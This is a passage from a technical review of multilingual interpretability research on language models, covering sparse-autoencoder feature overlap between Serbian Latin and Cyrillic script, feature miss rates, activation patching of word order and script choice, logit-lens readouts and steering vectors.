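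Comparing features at the last token probably makes the scripts look more alike than they would mid-sentence. Most of these sentences presumably end in a full stop, which is the same in both scripts, and by then the model has read the whole sentence. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead, the four comparisons kept the same order but were no longer clearly separated from their baselines. The 0.73 is good evidence about how the model represents a finished sentence, but the features at *grad* and *град* may overlap less.

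The language comparison is also an easy test because Serbian and Russian are related. Serbian and Tamil might share fewer features. Results vary by model. With Llama-3.1-8B and the Llama Scope SAEs, script overlap averaged only 0.48, though the overall pattern was similar.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, found a similar result in five Gemma 3 models. It used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Feature overlap between the two scripts averaged 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the 270-million-parameter model to 0.65 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Over the same range, the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the larger models did not have more features in common for every pair of texts.

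### What labelled features miss in Serbian

Even when two sets of features overlap a good deal, an individual feature can fail. Someone who finds a feature labelled "political leaders" still needs to know whether it responds to political leaders in Serbian.

To test this, Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and the Russian paraphrase of it, which makes it likely that they respond to content. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, where Claude Sonnet had written them. Karne used another model to discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language, which removed a third of them. For each remaining pair of a feature and a sentence, Karne then checked whether the feature was also active on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate is the share of pairs for which it was not:

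| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic divided by Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed an average of 30.1% of sentences across the two Serbian scripts, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian rate. The problem was worse in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model in this experiment, where features at layer 22 missed 53.8% of the Serbian sentences and 5.9% of the English paraphrases.

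Karne warns that the differences between languages are upper bounds, because the selection favoured English and Russian. Features were chosen because they were active on an English sentence, which made them more likely to be active on a paraphrase of it. Choosing them on Serbian sentences would have favoured Serbian instead. The comparison between Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script is more reliable because neither version was used to select features. The ratio at layer 53 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48, while layer 16 shows no detectable difference between the scripts.

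The features still respond to meaning in Cyrillic. At layer 53, they were active on 65% of the Cyrillic versions but on less than 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. But missing about a third of relevant sentences would be a serious weakness in a safety monitor, and a label such as "violent content" doesn't indicate that the feature misses them.

#### Are the labels wrong, or the features?

The labels have little effect on the miss rate. The gap between the two scripts was nearly the same when Karne kept every feature regardless of its label, and results were also similar with labels written by Gemini Flash Lite. The test therefore mainly measures how far the features extend to Serbian. The only problem with the labels is that readers will assume they apply to every language.

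Karne's manual check of 60 misses complicates this. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. A feature labelled "mice" clearly failed, since it was active on every version of a sentence about formerly diabetic mice except the Serbian Cyrillic one. A feature labelled "historical events" is harder to judge, because the sentence it missed in Cyrillic is about a photographer who died in hospital, which is hardly a historical event.

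In cases like the second, the label leaves out something the feature responds to in English and Russian. Many of the misses therefore come from labels that are incomplete even for English, which fits the low recognition rate Andrylie and colleagues found. Karne didn't check misses on English paraphrases in the same way, so it is unclear whether the problem is more common in Serbian.

A miss can also mean that a feature is weaker, not that its information is gone. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, which sets any activation below the threshold to zero, even if it falls just short. At layer 31, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop in strength would set about half of them to zero. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models under-activate useful features in this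 way when they solve problems in languages with less training text. Measuring activations before the threshold is applied would show how many of the Serbian misses fell just below it. Karne mentions another possibility, that a more general feature activates instead.

Karne suggests that the miss rates follow the amount of training text. English is the most common of these languages online and Serbian the least, and Serbia's internet registry estimates that Latin script accounts for about 70% of Serbian usage. The miss rates fit this order, but four versions of a text are too few to establish a cause. The explanation also leaves open whether the model represents rare forms more weakly or the SAE describes them less well. A probe trained on Cyrillic sentences could help by showing whether the hidden states still contain the concept of mice where the "mice" feature does not activate.

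### Why romanised text gives a different result

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to contradict the Serbian ones. They used a program to romanise FLORES+ sentences written in non-Latin scripts, with and without accent marks, and compared the features associated with each version in two Llama and two Gemma-2 models. The feature sets for the native and romanised versions usually had a Jaccard index below 0.3, and those for the romanised versions had almost nothing in common with those for English. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between SAE features for the native and romanised versions stayed low at every layer.

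Much of the disagreement may come from which features the studies count. Karne counted every feature that was active on a sentence. Verma and colleagues counted only those that single out a language, which they found with a measure called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each feature, it takes the share of tokens in each language that activate the feature, rescales these shares to add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

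$$\mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_{k} p_k\ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the rescaled share for language $k$. A feature active only in Hindi scores 0, while one equally active in 15 languages scores about 2.7. Verma and colleagues kept features with low scores. This excludes a feature that responds to floods in every language, although such a feature would raise the overlap in Karne's test.

Both results can therefore hold for the same model. Suppose a sentence activates 22 features in each script. Eighteen represent content and are active in both scripts, while the other four mark the script and are active only in that one. The Jaccard index for all features is 18/26, or 0.69, close to Karne's figure for Serbian. The index for the script markers alone is 0.

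Language-specific features are also rare in SAEs. Andrylie and colleagues applied a version of LAPE to Llama-3.2-1B, using the same SAEs that Verma and colleagues used for that model. Only 540 of about two million features counted as specific to one of 15 languages. Each had to be active on more than 10% of the language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and less than half as often in any other language. These features were mostly in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

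Hindi was the only one of the 15 languages written in Devanagari, so a feature that seems specific to Hindi may simply detect its script. Testing the feature on Marathi or Nepali, which also use Devanagari, would settle that. Verma and colleagues have evidence that script matters. When they shuffled the words in each sentence, which disrupts the grammar but not the script, the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. This supports their conclusion for features that mark a language, but not for all the features a model uses.

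#### Is romanised text simply unfamiliar?

Karne proposes another explanation, that romanised text is a "largely synthetic form" that rarely appears in training data, whereas people write Serbian in both scripts. Converting Hindi to Latin letters with a program therefore makes the text less natural as well as changing its script.

This is plausible for the text Verma and colleagues used. A converter that follows Devanagari letter by letter turns मेरा नाम ("my name") into something like *mērā nāma*, but people usually type *mera naam*. Removing the accent marks gives *mera nama*, which still doesn't match.

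Verma and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity with romanised text doesn't explain the low overlap between language features, because their larger models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, translated such text fairly well and the overlap was still low. But a model could translate romanised text well and still represent it as unusual, just as a reader can understand oddly spelled English while noticing the spelling. The patching experiment by Saji and colleagues, in which Gemma-2-9B extracted nearly the same meaning from Hindi in either script, doesn't settle the question either, because it tested meaning and not the features that mark a language.

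The simplest test would apply both ways of counting features to the same texts in the same model. For Serbian, this means running LAPE on the Latin and Cyrillic versions. For Hindi, it means comparing Devanagari with program-made romanisation and with spellings that people actually typed, while keeping the sentences the same:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Language-marking features differ between the two Serbian scripts, although most active features are shared | The studies disagree because they count different features |
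| Hindi typed by people shares many more features with Devanagari than program-made Hindi does | Unfamiliar spelling explains much of the low overlap |
| Both romanised forms of Hindi share few features with Devanagari, even when all active features count | The Serbian result doesn't extend to Hindi |

Until someone runs the comparison, the choice of features seems the stronger explanation, because it would produce a large difference even if the model had learned both scripts equally well. Differences in how well the model learned each script may also contribute.

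### Grammatical features that languages share

Features can also represent grammar, such as whether a noun is plural. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* looked for such features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using grammatically labeled sentences in 23 languages. The researchers trained a separate middle-layer probe for each combination of language and concept, then estimated which SAE features most influenced each probe and kept the top 32.

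For some concepts, the top features in different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured with the Jaccard index. Two sets of 32 features with that overlap have about 21 in common, whereas two random sets from a dictionary of this size would usually have none. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was greater for concepts that occur in more of the languages, such as number.

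The researchers also removed features to see how much the probes depended on them. For Llama-3-8B, removing every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages reduced the probes' average performance to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so this smaller group accounted for most of the drop.

These results are strong evidence that an SAE trained on mostly English text can find grammatical features that are useful in many languages. But the test ranks features by their effect on a probe, so it doesn't show that the model itself uses them. Some of the shared features also combine more than one grammatical concept. The features for singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6%, probably because many languages mark gender and number with the same ending. Labeling one of these overlapping features as only "singular" or only "masculine"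 would be misleading.

These findings are largely compatible with the Serbian misses. A concept such as "plural" occurs in nearly every sentence, so an SAE has many examples to learn it from, whereas "mice" is rare even in English. However, Serbian was not among the 23 languages, and a feature shared between languages isn't necessarily active every time the concept appears.

### Training SAEs on English or on many languages

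If English training text causes the misses, training SAEs on more languages should help. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Turkish and Tibetan. All other settings were the same.

The researchers judged the SAEs by how well their features could switch the language of a model's output. They gave the model an instruction in one language to translate an English sentence, then steered it towards a different language. The table shows how often the output was in the intended language and how it scored on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public SAEs that other teams trained.

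| Model and layer | SAE | Intended language | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 73.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | English only | 52.2% | 73.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | Gemma Scope | 45.0% | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | English only | 60.9% | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Llama Scope | 0.1% | 2.7 |

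The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion that multilingual SAEs consistently outperform English-only ones. On Gemma-2, the gains at this layer are small. On Llama-3.1, multilingual training improved translation quality but made the output less likely to be in the intended language. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1, the English-only SAE scored much higher on COMET (31.9 against 11.3), though steering with either SAE almost never produced the intended language there.

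The English-only SAEs also did far better than the public ones at the layers in the table, so the language of the training text can't explain the difference on its own. The paper attributes Llama Scope's failure partly to English-heavy training text and partly to its design, but an SAE trained only on English worked on the same model. The design or the steering strength is therefore a more likely cause. The researchers used one strength for all three SAEs on each model, and it may not have suited Llama Scope. The lower script overlap that Karne found with Llama-3.1-8B might likewise come from Llama Scope as much as from the model.

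The experiment may also understate the benefits of multilingual text. The researchers prepared 2.1 billion tokens for each set, but each SAE trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. An equal split would give each language fewer than 6 million tokens.

Steering is also an indirect test of whether an SAE represents hidden states accurately. After changing the features, the researchers added back the part of the hidden state that the SAE had failed to rebuild. This preserves output quality, but it means an SAE could represent Hindi poorly and still steer well. The paper doesn't test whether the labelled features are active on the right sentences.

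Running Karne's 300 sentences through both sets of SAEs would test that directly. The 21 languages include Russian and Polish but not Serbian, so the test would also show whether training on related languages helps. If features from the multilingual SAEs missed far fewer Serbian sentences than those from the English-only SAEs, the English training text would explain at least part of the gap. If both sets missed the same number of sentences, and missed more in Cyrillic than in Latin script, the gap would more likely come from the model itself.

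## Interventions that test what the readouts suggest

A lens, probe or sparse feature shows what someone can extract from a hidden state, but the model may not use that information. Suppose a lens gives *flower* at layer 20 while a model is writing the Hindi word फूल (*phūl*). The later layers might turn the English word into the Hindi one, or they might build *phūl* from other information in the hidden state. The readout is the same either way, so researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

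Interventions can insert information or remove it. Inserting a state from another run tests whether that state is enough to change the output, while removing a component tests whether the output depends on it. The results can differ when two components do the same job, because removing one may change nothing even though either would be enough. An intervention can also create a hidden state that the model never produces by itself, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to what is being tested. Good experiments therefore include controls, such as inserting a state from an unrelated prompt or patching randomly chosen components.

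### One patching run, step by step

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examines how models translate between languages with different word orders. French puts most adjectives after the noun, while Dutch puts them before it. One experiment with Llama 3 8B works like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt that gives "I saw the green car" in English and begins the French translation, *J'ai vu la*. The next word should be *voiture* ("car").
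2. Run it on a second prompt that gives "I saw the red chair" and begins the Dutch translation, *Ik zag de*. The next word should be *rode* ("red"). Save the hidden state at the last token after every layer.
3. Run the French prompt again, but after one chosen layer, replace the hidden state at the last token with the saved Dutch one. Let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Record the probabilities of the possible next words, and repeat for each layer.

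The two prompts differ in word order, language and content, so the predicted word shows which of these the inserted state has changed:

| Layer patched | Predicted word | What now follows the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | *voiture* (French, "car") | nothing |
| 14–16 | *verte* (French, "green") | word order |
| 17–18 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| 19 onwards | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and content |

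After the swap, later layers can still attend to the earlier tokens of the French prompt and recover whatever the inserted state lacks. With a patch at layer 14, they still recover the green car and the request for French, but the model now starts with the adjective, which is wrong in French. This suggests that by layer 14 the last position already encodes whether to start with the noun or the adjective, and later layers don't revise it.

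The study ran similar tests on Llama 3, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, using three constructions in languages that included Russian, Turkish, Chinese and Japanese but none from India. In eight of the nine combinations of model and construction, word order came first, then language, then content. Three of those eight are weaker evidence for a separate word-order stage because they come from mGPT, where patching raised the probability of a word that had only the new word order by at most 0.02. In the other two models, the rise was between 0.05 and 0.10, and the sequence held in five of six cases.

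The late position of content is also partly an artifact of how the averages are computed. They use the layer where each effect is largest, and patching at the final layer always reproduces the second prompt's answer. The layer where content first switches, as in the French and Dutch example, is more informative.

When Llama 3 translates the German for "I saw the red apple" into French, the logit lens shows *apple* in the middle layers, because the noun comes before the adjective in French. When the model translates from French into German, the lens shows *red*. If the model were composing an English sentence and then translating it word by word, *red* should come first both times. In mGPT, whose training text had no dominant language, the lens shows no English at all.

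The researchers also traced word order to individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. While the model translated into French, they replaced one head's output with its average output for another target language. Substituting the German average shifted the prediction towards the adjective, which German puts before the noun, while the average for Vietnamese, which puts nouns first like French, had little effect. The shifts were small, as expected from changing a single head.

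But the head's average outputs were no more similar between languages with the same word order than between languages with different word orders. A tool that compares languages by the similarity of the model's internal states could therefore miss a component that has the same function in two languages.

### Switching between scripts

Saji and colleagues left open whether the Latin spellings in a model's last layers help it produce the native script. Gurgurov and colleagues studied how models choose a script, first with the lens and then with interventions. They asked five Llama and Aya models to transliterate about 130 Malayalam words, that is, to write them in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek script without translating them. When Llama-2-13B transliterates the Malayalam word for "tiger", the lens shows *ka*, *adu* and *va* before the model writes *kaduva* in Devanagari.

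Romanised pieces appeared in the last ten layers for all five target scripts, more often than Saji and colleagues found in their tasks. As in that earlier study, short Latin strings could have matched by accident. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

For the steering test, they used 900 pairs of sentences in Hindi and Arabic, with each sentence in its native script and in Latin letters. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the average hidden state for the native script from the average for Latin letters and rescaled the result to length 1:

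$$v_\ell=\frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{Latin}}-\bar h_\ell^{\text{native}}}{\|\bar h_\ell^{\text{Latin}}-\bar h_\ell^{\text{native}}\|}$$

They then added a multiple of $v_\ell$ at every layer while the model answered 70 new prompts. When asked in Devanagari how to manage time better, the steered Llama-3.1-8B gave sensible advice in romanised Hindi. Subtracting the vector moved answers from Latin letters to the native script. Switching to the native script was more reliable than switching to Latin letters, and worked almost every time, even with weak steering.

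#### Five attention heads

To find the components involved, Gurgurov and colleagues ran 50 sentences in both scripts and patched one attention head at a time at the last token. For each patch, they measured the change in this margin:

$$m=\log\sum_{t\in\text{native}}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in\text{Latin}}e^{z_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$. One sum covers tokens that begin with a native-script character, and the other covers tokens that begin with a Latin character. A positive change means the patch shifted the scores toward the native script.

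In Llama-3.1-8B, five heads in layers 20 to 30 stood out for Hindi. Gurgurov and colleagues patched these heads while the model answered new prompts, either for the first generated token only or for every token. The table shows how often the answer changed script:

| Direction | First token only | Every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

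Intervening on five random heads never changed the script, and intervening on only the top three usually didn't either. The difference between the columns suggests that the model selects a script repeatedly as it generates text, rather than once at the start.

These heads are enough to switch the output to Devanagari, but the model can usually write Devanagari without them. When Gurgurov and colleagues set the outputs of the ten strongest heads to zero on Devanagari prompts, only 20% of the answers switched to Latin letters, so the model must have other ways to produce the script.

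#### Why Latin script has no obvious switch

No head stood out for Latin output. Single heads changed the margin by up to about 2 in the Devanagari direction but only about 0.3 in the Latin direction. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that Latin script is the default. On this view, Devanagari output depends on an explicit signal, which a few heads can supply, and Latin output depends mostly on the absence of that signal.

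A tool that changes one component at a time and ranks the effects can miss a mechanism spread across many components. Such a search finds a compact mechanism for Devanagari but nothing comparable for Latin script, although the model can write in Latin letters. If a hundred heads each moved the margin by 0.03, their combined effect could exceed that of one head that moved it by 2, but each would look like noise. Failing to find a localised component is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a mechanism.

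The comparison between switching to Devanagari and switching to Latin is also somewhat uneven. Gurgurov and colleagues ranked heads by the sum of their effects in both directions, and the much larger Devanagari effects dominate that sum. The top-ranked heads were a poor choice for switching to Latin, though using the top ten narrowed the gap between the two directions. For Arabic, the chart's caption reverses the directions, so the result for single heads is clearest in Hindi.

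#### Latin letters or English?

The steering vector also worked on languages that were not used to build it. In most cases, it changed output in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and Chinese characters to Latin letters. Reversing it had less predictable results, sometimes moving Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. The vector therefore seems to separate Latin from non-Latin writing, without specifying which non-Latin script to use.

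But for these languages, the test identified scripts by their characters alone, so an English answer would have counted as a successful switch to Latin script. Head patching can also change the language. In one example, given a Marathi prompt for a short story, the patched model writes in romanised Hindi instead of romanised Marathi. Counting the language as well as the script would help show whether the default is Latin script or specific languages written in it.

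None of these interventions tests whether the model uses romanised spelling as a step towards native spelling. They change which script the model writes in, but they don't target the Latin-script pieces that appear in the lens readouts. A direct test would replace *ka* in the late layers with the first syllable of another romanised word. If the Devanagari spelling changed to match, the romanised form would be part of how the model computes the native spelling.

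### An English signal before the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to separate the language of an answer from its content. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. That token is always the colon after the name of the target language, so the positions match however the tokeniser splits the sentence.

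The study covered 22 such pairs of translation directions among ten languages, including Hindi, Kashmiri, Khmer, Russian and Ukrainian. To find out what an inserted state contributes, Qian and Scherrer compared several versions:

- the state from the successful translation of the same sentence
- the state from the successful translation of a different sentence
- the average of all the successful states
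- the original failing state plus the average difference between successful and failing states.

The state must carry information specific to that sentence if only the first version helps, and general information if all the versions work equally well.

Both kinds of result occurred in Gemma-3-4B, one layer apart. In six pairs, the successful run was a translation into English and the failing one a translation into another language. Patching these pairs before layer 15 had almost no effect, while at layer 16 all four versions turned many outputs into English. Qian and Scherrer scored each output's overlap with the English reference translation on a 100-point scale. Patching at layer 15 raised this score by about 8 points over the unpatched output, and patching at layer 16 raised it by 28.5, whether the inserted state came from the right sentence or the wrong one. At layer 17, states from the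 right sentence began to do better, raising the score by 36.1 points, compared with 31.8 for states from the wrong one.

A reading-comprehension test gave the same layer for content. It used questions the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Inserting the state from the correctly answered version into the other version gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Inserting a state from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

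When the successful run was a translation into a language other than English, the switch usually came later. The sequence was the same in all three models:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific non-English target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column has the weakest support because it comes from pairs of related languages, Nynorsk (a written standard of Norwegian) with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. In Gemma, at most 12% and 8% of those outputs changed language. Patches that replaced Khmer with Chinese or Hindi worked more often, in 44% and 42% of cases. The low rates don't show that the model lacks a signal for the target language, because later layers can still get the language's name from other positions in the prompt. In Llama, the switch to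 English also built up over several layers, so it is less clear that it came one layer before the change in content.

#### What the lens curves add

Qian and Scherrer applied the logit lens to the same prompts and added up the probabilities of tokens in each script. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the Latin-script share stayed near 50% until layer 15, then rose to 56% at layer 16 and 94% at layer 19. The share of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. For translation into Russian, the Cyrillic share stayed between 5% and 10% through layer 23, reached 38% at layer 24 and ended at 97%. For translation into Chinese, the share of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24.

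Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle-layer signal pushes the output towards English and other well-resourced Latin-script languages by default, rather than towards the requested language. This changes how to interpret an English word in a lens readout. At layer 16, a state taken from any sentence pushes the output towards English equally well, so the signal can't be an English translation of the sentence.

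If the model next adds a concept that isn't tied to any language, the lens could show the English word for it because the concept and the default are present together. *Flower* could then appear before *phūl* without any internal translation into English. This fits Wendler and colleagues' idea of a concept space and counts against a literal pivot through English words. English may still shape the concept, as Schut and colleagues argue, but these patches don't test that.

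The patches alone also don't establish that English is the model's default. The states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English, so they show how early the model settles on English on request, but not that an English signal is present when it translates into Hindi. The lens curves are some evidence for that signal, although the English words in the Nynorsk example may come partly from the English source text. A better test would be to remove the English direction while the model translates from Hindi into Chinese. The translation should get worse if the model needs an English intermediate, but still work if English is only a default.

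The order here also seems to conflict with *Separating Syntax from Language*, where the target language usually comes before content. The choice of languages may be part of the explanation. Dutch is well resourced and uses Latin script, so it could settle early, as English does in Qian and Scherrer's results. But the earlier averages combine Latin-script languages with Japanese and Chinese, so we would need results broken down by script to tell whether the Latin-script ones settle as early as Dutch.

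#### A switch that sparse features don't reproduce

Qian and Scherrer also tried to switch the output language with SAE features. In Gemma, adding the average difference between states switched most outputs to English, but adding or removing a few hand-checked language features left the share of English outputs at its original 0–5%. Sparse features described the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish well, but changing them didn't switch the output language. A feature can therefore mark a language without controlling it at that position, and the direction that does control it may not match any small set of features.

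Poor SAEs could also produce such failures, so Qian and Scherrer measured how accurately each one rebuilt the hidden states:

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{\|\hat h-h\|}{\|h\|}$$

Fidelity was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama, so the Gemma result is reasonably informative. Qian and Scherrer didn't run the language-switching test on Llama because its SAEs lost too much information. Those SAEs came from Llama Scope, the same collection Karne used when finding lower overlap between the Serbian scripts, which is another reason to suspect that the SAEs affected Karne's result.

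### When the English answer is right and the final answer is wrong

If a lens decodes the correct answer in English from a model's hidden state, but the model then gives a wrong answer in Japanese, either the lens has misread the state or the model has failed to use the information in it. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in Llama-3.2-3B. They asked it to complete factual statements, such as one about Thailand's main religion, in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, with English for comparison.

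The model got only 21.3% of the non-English items right. In 21.7% of its errors, the correct English answer was the lens's top token at layer 21. Lu and colleagues infer that the model usually recalls facts in an English-centred form and then converts them into the language of the question. If so, these errors occur during the conversion.

The English stage isn't always visible, even when the model answers correctly. In the paper's own counts, the correct English answer was not the lens's top prediction at layer 21 for 123 of 508 correct non-English answers, or about a quarter. The model may recall some facts another way, or the lens may miss the English stage in these cases. The English word could also appear at another layer or just below the top position.

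When asked directly to translate the same answers, the model was correct 56.1% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden states over translation prompts, subtracted the average over factual prompts, and added the difference at layer 21. Among items with the correct English answer at that layer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%, averaged over the five languages.

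The vector is an average over many facts and languages, so it can't have supplied the missing answers. The model must already have had them, which makes the lens readings for the repaired cases more credible. But the model may have held each answer as a concept, with the English word as a by-product, since the repair would have worked just as well in that case.

The vector may also help by getting the model to answer immediately with a single word. Translation prompts ask for this, but a factual sentence can continue with a filler word or a phrase. In Chinese, the share of successful conversions rose from 0% to 67%, and a starting point of exactly zero suggests that the form of the answer may have been a problem. Without Chinese, the average rose from 49% to 68%. Testing a vector from another task with one-word answers, such as copying, would show how much of the gain comes from translation.

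The before and after figures also don't cover exactly the same items, because the intervention raised the share of non-English items with a correct English answer at layer 21 from 29% to 34%. Tracking each original failure individually would give a more accurate repair rate.

For the more common errors, where the lens found no correct English answer, Lu and colleagues used a second vector. They averaged hidden states from prompts that included five worked examples and inserted the result at layer 3. This raised the share of correct English answers in the middle layers to 52% and final accuracy in the five languages from 20% to 39%. Using both vectors together raised that accuracy to 41%. The second vector also raised accuracy on English prompts from 61% to 72%, so its benefit isn't limited to non-English failures. Putting the five worked examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors.

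In another experiment, Lu and colleagues disabled the attention heads that matter most when the model recalls facts in English, to test whether it needs them in the other languages. Accuracy dropped on items the model had answered correctly, while its wrong answers barely changed. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same components to recall facts across languages, and that it doesn't use them when it answers incorrectly. It doesn't show that these shared components work in English words.

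### Training models without English

One way to test whether a shared space depends on English is to remove English from the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 90% to 20%. An additional model was trained without English, on 25% of each of the other four languages. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters.

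A cross-layer transcoder resembles an SAE, but it describes what the model computes instead of rebuilding a single hidden state. It reads the input to one layer's feed-forward step, which processes each token position separately. It then computes features that together predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and later ones. The researchers trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, so English didn't dominate them even when it dominated the model.

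They gave each feature an entropy score similar to LAPE, scaled from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all five). In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. Without English, the average still peaked around layers 5 and 6.

A shared middle stage can therefore form without English dominating the training data, or even appearing in it. The researchers call this stage an architectural property, but that claim goes further than their evidence. Their 4-layer models didn't show the pattern, and all their models are tiny by current standards. A feature that is active in five languages may also serve a different function in each, though the researchers traced connections between features and found similar multilingual groups across the training mixes.

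A model trained only on Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Chinese would test Gurgurov and colleagues' idea that Latin script is the default. The model trained without English doesn't test it, because half of its training text was in French and German, which use Latin script.

English still influenced how the models represented other languages. As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between other languages' language-specific features and those for English rose from 77% to 84%. Languages can thus share a middle stage whatever the mix of training text, but the mix determines how closely that stage resembles one of them. This also explains how Wendler and colleagues could find English in Llama-2 while the lens showed none in mGPT.

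The researchers focused their interventions on the last layers, where a few features are active on more than half of a language's tokens. When they set one language's features to zero and added another's, words in the second language moved up the model's ranking, but getting exactly the right word usually required further changes. Dominant languages had fewer of these features, which the researchers also attribute to English being the default output. This matches the asymmetry in Gurgurov and colleagues' results, although the two studies used different tools.

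The study also found a problem specific to Arabic. The tokeniser often split Arabic words into small pieces, even though it was trained on equal amounts of each language, and much of the computation in the first layers, up to layer 3, went into recombining them. Comparing Arabic and English at the same early layer may therefore mean comparing a partly recombined word with a complete one.

### Tests of inflection

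Tests of word order, script and factual recall leave out much of what makes a language morphologically rich, such as case endings and verb agreement. Studying these features calls for comparing circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task. Lu and colleagues cite a case study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on how similar the circuits for subject–verb agreement are across languages. *Separating Syntax from Language* did not test grammatical case and cautions that case may rely on different mechanisms from word order.

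Such a comparison could start with gender agreement in Hindi verbs. A researcher could use two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is *laṛkā* ("boy") or *laṛkī* ("girl"), so that the verb should be *gayā* or *gaī* ("went"). Copying the hidden state at the end of *laṛkī* into the *laṛkā* run, one layer at a time, would show where the model stores the gender that determines the verb. Patching attention heads at the position before the verb would show which heads carry the gender information there. Repeating the test with the Russian pair *khodil* and *khodila* would show whether the same heads matter.

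The tokeniser could spoil this experiment. In Devanagari, गया (*gayā*) and गई (*gaī*) begin with the same letter, and some tokenisers make that letter a separate token. The verb's first token would then be the same for both genders, and a test that scored only that token would detect no component that carries gender. To avoid this, the researcher would have to include the shared letter in the prompt and measure the token after it.
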